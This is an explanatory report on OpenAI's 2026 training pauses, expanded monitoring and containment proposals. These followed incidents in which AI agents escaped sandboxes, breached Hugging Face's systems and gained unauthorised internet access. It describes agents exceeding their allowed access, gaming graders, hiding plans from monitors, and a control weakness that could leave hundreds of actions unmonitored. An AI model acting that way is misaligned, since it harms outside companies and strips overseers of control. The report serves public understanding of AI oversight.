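In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened during an evaluation, not a training run, but it changed how OpenAI trains its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had breached three companies during testing.

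In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

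On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access during a training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

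During this pause, on September 29, OpenAI published proposals for reinforcement learning on frontier models. The Indian Express describes three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding exploits, check training data with both AI agents and people, and have graders penalise attempts to game the environment. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress.
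- **Containment.** Developers should use models from the current training run to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model could touch, then close the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. Developers should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them.

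OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see the model's written reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model could learn to leave out the plan and still cheat, and monitors would lose a useful warning. The proposals cover only training, and OpenAI says it expects them to change.

In the terms used for robots, the grader supplies a penalty, the sandbox blocks actions and the live monitor provides a stop signal. Unlike a shield, a sandbox isn't computed from an exact model of the environment, because no one has such a model of a large computer network. When OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems, the agents found unknown flaws and escaped. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement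 in which the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

Evidence from outside OpenAI is more mixed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported on October 22 that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

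OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, on an incident it already knew about.

By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. The company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The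 control operates in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own shutdown mechanism.
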